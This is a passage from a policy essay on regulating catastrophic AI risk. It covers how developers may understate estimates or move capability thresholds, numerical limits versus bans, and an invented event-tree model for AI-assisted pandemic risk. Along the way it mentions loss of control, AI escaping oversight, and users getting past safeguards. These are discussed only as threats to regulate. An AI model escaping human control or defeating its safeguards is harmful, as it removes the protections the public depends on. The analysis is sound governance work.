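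The surveyed experts worried that companies would play down their risks to stay under a limit. The difference between Anthropic's public and private wording in August shows how a company could do this without saying anything false. Anthropic's best estimate was slightly below 2, and it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "less than 2" was defensible but less informative than "about 2". Earlier that year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A regulator should be suspicious if a developer's estimates are repeatedly just under the limit, and should ask for the full range of estimates and an evaluator who has seen the unredacted evidence.

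Companies can also move a limit as they approach it. Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026 and revised it again in April and July. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the old threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". The later changes don't look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. The July revision narrowed the definition by excluding AI-driven gains that only offset a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. But in 2024 the company did loosen its rules, deciding that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level it had first chosen, would no longer trigger stronger safeguards.

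Some revisions are necessary because early definitions of new dangers are often bad. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a list of changes with the reasons for them, as Anthropic does. A regulator could go further and require any system already in training when a limit changes to meet both the old and new limits.

The baseline can also rise with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to their rivals'. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Suppose five companies each add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Each can say that the other four already create a risk of about 4 in 1,000, so its own system raises the risk by only a quarter.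 All five would be right, even though the companies making this argument create all of the risk. The regulator in the worked case avoids this problem by comparing every system with a world without advanced AI.

### Numerical limits and absolute prohibitions

Price's upper bound of 1 in 10 million is one of the few numerical limits anyone has proposed for AI. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT suggested that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of a very powerful AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton and the supposed limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The calculation would give the public an estimate of the risk but no limit to compare it with.

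The best argument for a numerical threshold is that outsiders can see when a company changes it, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Even an imprecise number helps, because a company that writes down 1 in 10,000 and later changes it to 1 in 1,000 has to explain why.

Other people want governments to rule out some kinds of AI altogether. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable at any level. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

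A prohibition is attractive because nobody has to estimate a very small probability, which may be impossible for extinction. An inspector can check whether a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or let an AI train its successor without human approval. But a ban has this advantage only if it covers something a developer can choose not to do. A rule that no AI may ever escape human control amounts to a probability limit of zero, and a developer could never prove that it had complied.

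Bans therefore work well for a short list of actions that inspectors can observe, and numerical limits work well for the risk that remains when developers avoid those actions. Because a ban applies even when the benefits of an action would be large, the list should contain only actions that could plausibly lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

### From a yearly limit to a capability threshold

A developer can't test whether an AI model meets a limit of "1 in 100 million a year", so it needs a risk model that connects the limit to something it can test. One suitable kind is the event tree, which starts with an event and branches into what could happen next.

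Here is one branch for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a million people. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 2 |
| A group uses this AI system and gets past its safeguards | s |
| It obtains the starting materials | 1 in 10 |
| The system's help makes the difference in producing a working pathogen | h |
| The group releases it before anyone stops them | 1 in 2 |
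| The outbreak kills at least a million people | 1 in 10 |

The added yearly risk is the product of all six:

2 × s × 1/10 × h × 1/2 × 1/10 = s × h ÷ 100

Here h is the increase in a group's chance of success in the laboratory. If that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 without the system to 1 in 100 with it, h is about 1 in 100. To meet the million-death limit of 1 in 100 million, s × h must be at most 1 in 1 million. This gives a capability threshold and a matching standard for safeguards.

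| Increase in laboratory success (h) | Highest acceptable chance that a group gets past the safeguards (s) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Any |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

For a model that anyone can download, s could be close to 1, because users can remove the safeguards. To meet the threshold, such a model would have to add almost nothing to a group's chance of success.

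These thresholds are hard to test directly. Suppose 150 novices try a harmless version of the laboratory work with the model's help and all of them fail. Their true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. If h is 2%, the safeguards must fail no more than 1 time in 20,000. To show that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 failed attempts. It would instead test the model for an easier ability that comes earlier, such as spotting why an experiment went wrong, and require strong safeguards once the model has that ability.

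If the number of groups and the two estimates of 1 in 10 are each too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times the estimate. If the groups clever enough to defeat the safeguards are also ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, that multiplies the risk by another ten. The regulator should publish every step of the calculation, so that critics can challenge particular steps and developers know which evidence would change their threshold.

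### The worked case

Suppose a developer applies for a licence for a system that raises a group's chance of success in the laboratory by 1 in 100. The developer's tests suggest that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the system and getting past its safeguards. The added yearly risk of a pandemic that kills a million people is then 1 in 10 million, ten times the limit.

SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but it wouldn't set a maximum risk. Under the EU Code, the developer would compare the system with tiers it had defined itself. Anthropic's policy would require an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk, and OpenAI's would require the company to decide whether it had sufficiently minimised the risk. A careless company might release the system without breaking any of these rules, though a careful one might refuse to. The hypothetical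 regulator, by contrast, would refuse the licence until the developer had made the safeguards ten times as reliable or found evidence that one of the other steps was less likely.

The regulator can't derive the extinction limit from the pandemic chain. An analyst could add a final step, the chance that an outbreak that kills a million people goes on to kill everyone, but the result would leave out loss of control. Nobody can yet fill in a comparable chain for that danger, so the regulator needs a trigger for it that doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is a reasonable candidate, because faster research could bring new dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

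The consequence of reaching the threshold should be stricter than in Anthropic's own plan. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even insiders couldn't use them to cause one. Ideally, it says, third parties would judge these arguments. The regulator could make this recommendation a licence condition and forbid further training beyond the threshold until it has accepted the argument. Every developer it licenses would face the same condition, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for not committing to it alone. Developers in other countries could still go ahead.
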